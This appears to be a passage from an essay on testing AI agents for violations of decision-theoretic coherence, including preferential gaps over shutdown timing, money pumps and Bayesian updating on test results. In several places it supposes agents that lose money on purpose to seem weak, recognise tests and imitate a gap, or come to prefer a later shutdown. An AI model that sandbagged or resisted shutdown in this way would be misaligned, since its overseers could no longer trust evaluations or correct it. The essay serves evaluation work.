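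Yudkowsky predicts only that people won't be able to name beforehand a large violation of coherence that would set back an advanced agent's goals. He doesn't claim that the agent will be fully coherent. In his example, an agent gives a theorem a low probability, then gives a higher probability to the theorem and a certain lemma together, because thinking of the lemma helped it see a proof. No agent with limited computing power can avoid every error of this kind.

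If an evaluator correctly predicts that an agent will buy three taxi rides that take it back to where it started, then nothing has yet optimised the agent hard on choices like these, and in this respect it isn't more capable than the people testing it. This is mildly reassuring, since an agent that can't see an obvious trap in a series of trades may also struggle to plan around its overseers.

The inference is weaker than it looks, for three reasons:

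- It applies only to violations that cost the agent something. Yudkowsky allows that harmless incoherence might survive because it isn't worth removing. A gap is the clearest candidate, so an evaluator can't conclude that an agent is weak because it has one.
- An agent may be poor at trading and very good at something else. People make Allais's choices and still write malicious software. Yudkowsky also leaves room for a powerful system that someone builds by putting a great deal of computing power into fixed algorithms and then prevents from improving itself.
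- An agent that wanted to seem weak could lose imaginary money on purpose.

An evaluator can also infer little from the violation about the next version of the agent. If Yudkowsky is right, further optimisation will remove the violation, so the evidence that today's agent is limited will be out of date once training resumes. The evaluator also can't tell from the cycle which ranking will replace it.

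Yudkowsky says that building an incoherent agent for safety might be possible, but developers would have to contend with the pressures that produce the agent and any that it applies to itself. He also says that, without further safeguards, a safe method shouldn't depend on advanced agents becoming coherent.

### An illustrative calculation

An evaluator seldom gets a decisive result, so it helps to ask how far each test should move their opinion. The numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose a model chooses at random between a short run and a long run, and keeps doing so when one improves. The evaluator considers three explanations and gives them these prior probabilities:

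- noise that the earlier checks missed: 0.5
- a durable gap: 0.2
- a preference that the agent would revise if it mattered: 0.3

The evaluator then makes the stakes ten times larger and runs a money pump. The agent keeps the pattern and loses nothing to the pump. The evaluator now judges how probable this combined result would be under each explanation, multiplies each probability by that explanation's prior, and divides each product by the sum of the products.

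| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Durable gap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.65 |
| Preference it would revise | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.245 | 1 (before rounding) |

The durable gap has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely. If the agent had instead dropped the pattern or lost money, the probabilities under the same assumptions would have been about 0.63 for noise, 0.32 for the revisable preference and 0.05 for the durable gap.

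The answer depends heavily on the middle column, which is mostly judgement. An agent that would eventually revise its preferences may need far more than a tenfold increase to start thinking about them. If so, the evaluator might give the result a probability of 0.5 under the third explanation. The posteriors would then be about 0.07 for noise, 0.48 for a durable gap and 0.45 for a revisable preference, and the tests would do little to distinguish the last two.

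Omitting an explanation can matter just as much. Suppose the evaluator moves 0.1 of the prior from noise to the possibility that the agent recognises the test and is imitating a gap. Such an agent would probably do as well as one with a real gap, so the evaluator also gives it a likelihood of 0.8. The probability of a durable gap is now 0.50 and that of imitation is 0.25. Imitation is still half as likely as a durable gap, as it was before the test, and no number of similar tests will change that ratio. The evaluator needs a test on which the two kinds of agent would behave differently, such as one hidden inside ordinary work.

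Even if the gap is almost certainly durable, that doesn't make the agent safe. The agent that sometimes deletes backups, for example, might have a very durable gap.

### Five follow-up tests

The evaluator can separate the explanations further by changing one thing at a time. I have listed the tests roughly in order of cost.

| Test | If the violation survives | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more reasoning | The agent may endorse the pattern | It was probably a slip or a habit |
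| Raise the stakes | Carelessness about small amounts doesn't explain it | It offers no protection when the stakes are high |
| Run a money pump | With no loss, the agent probably has a protective policy; with repeated losses, it is exploitable | The agent responds to losses and may change again |
| Offer a binding commitment | If the agent refuses to change its preferences, it shows no wish to revise them | If it pays to change them, it would probably revise them elsewhere |
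| Retest after further training | It can withstand that kind of training | The finding applies only to the version tested |

An evaluator can give the agent more time to reason, and should then read its reasons as well as count its choices. If the agent explains that it has no basis for ranking a short run against a long one, that supports a gap in its preferences. If it concludes after longer reasoning that a later shutdown would let it achieve more, it has developed a preference for later shutdown, which is dangerous. Longer reasoning can also encourage the agent to work out what answer an examiner wants, so the evaluator should pair this test with one that has no visible examiner.

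*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) has a useful format for changing the stakes gradually. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, rated in the prompt from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). Another version replaces shutdown with human oversight. An evaluator could raise the points as well, since one extra point is a very small temptation. They should also remove the sentence that gives the model the goal of maximising its points, because a model that picks 3 may otherwise only be following instructions.

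Offering more tokens doesn't necessarily raise the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models that their tokens would determine something else, such as extra computing power or money for a person, and eight changed their choices in response to at least one such consequence. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. So an evaluator may learn less by multiplying the tokens by ten than by giving them a use. In a closed test environment, the tokens could buy computing time that the agent really can spend on the rest of its task.

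The range of stakes tested also matters. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion and α = 0.000001 looks risk-neutral in any test with ordinary sums, and a gap that persists when the stakes rise tenfold may close when they rise a thousandfold.

The evaluator can also run a money pump, using Yudkowsky's die and switch for a model with Allais preferences, or the souring and sweetening pumps for a model with a gap in its preferences. The evaluator should include some trades that are good for the model, because a model that refuses every offer will never lose money and will reveal nothing about its preferences. After the pump, the evaluator should offer the original choices again, one at a time. If the model has stopped losing money but still chooses as it did before, it has probably found a policy that avoids the losses without changing its preferences. If its choices have changed too,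 it may have revised its preferences, as the danger argument predicts.

Andrews describes indices that measure how much money someone could extract from an agent by exploiting its inconsistent choices. These are more informative than a count of violations, since ten cycles worth a cent each give an agent less reason to change than one cycle worth $1,000.

The evaluator can offer the agent two binding commitments in a sandbox, where neither has any effect outside the test. The first fixes a plan for the coming choices. The second changes how the agent will choose from then on, for example by making it always rank long runs above short ones of equal quality. An agent with Allais preferences might well give something up for the first commitment without wanting to change those preferences. Giving something up for the second would be much stronger evidence that the agent would remove the violation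 if it could.

If the violation is a gap in the agent's preferences, the evaluator should also offer the second commitment without asking for anything in return, since the agent has no clear reason to refuse it. If the agent accepts, developers would have to preserve the gap with external controls, such as preventing the agent from editing itself.

Further training is the most expensive test and probably the most important, because developers keep training their models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a design for it. The study uses three methods: imitating examples, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the model the last one produced, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what the model inherited. The study therefore compares five paths, which all begin with imitation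 and then add one of the other methods, both in either order, or neither.

An evaluator could train copies of a model along the same five paths and then test each copy for the violation. If it disappears only on paths that include reinforcement learning, developers know to watch that stage. If it persists on all five, it is more likely to persist through the next update, though a different kind of training could still remove it.

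Training can weaken a violation without targeting it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues made a model's probabilities less exploitable through reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts, without training directly for consistency. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-training makes models more consistent at agentic tasks but reduces the range of solutions they reach over many attempts. The study wasn't about preferences, but if training narrows choices in the same way, an even split between short and long runs could drift to 90 to 10 without anyone intending it and without the agent revising anything. An evaluator who sees a gap disappear after training therefore shouldn't assume that the agent removed it.

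### Passing every test

An agent that breaks no axiom can still be dangerous, because the axioms don't specify what it should want. For example, an agent that wants to turn the world into paperclips could pass every test of the axioms.

High scores aren't rare. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 shopping-style problems about risk, time, other people and food. Its average score was above 0.997 on an index where 1 means that no choices conflict, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, but even a perfect score on harder problems wouldn't have shown what the model was aiming at.

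A model may also pass only in the role it was playing during the test. Andrews mentions a study by Wen, who found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency on this kind of test. Users often assign such roles, so an evaluator who tests only the default assistant may miss violations that appear in use.

Andrews also proposes using the scores as penalties in training. That could make models more reliable, but passing the same kind of test later would be weaker evidence, because the developers had trained for it. The penalties could also remove a gap that developers had deliberately left in an agent's preferences. An agent with a gap between two baskets of goods may buy one today and the other tomorrow, even though both were affordable each time. The shopping test can count that as a conflict, and the penalty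 would push the agent to rank the baskets. A developer who wanted to keep a gap between run lengths would have to exclude those choices from the penalised set.

If an agent is supposed to have a preferential gap between guaranteed run lengths, a perfect score on choices between them is a bad sign, because it means the agent now ranks them. The evaluator should then find out whether the agent will give something up to get the longer run.
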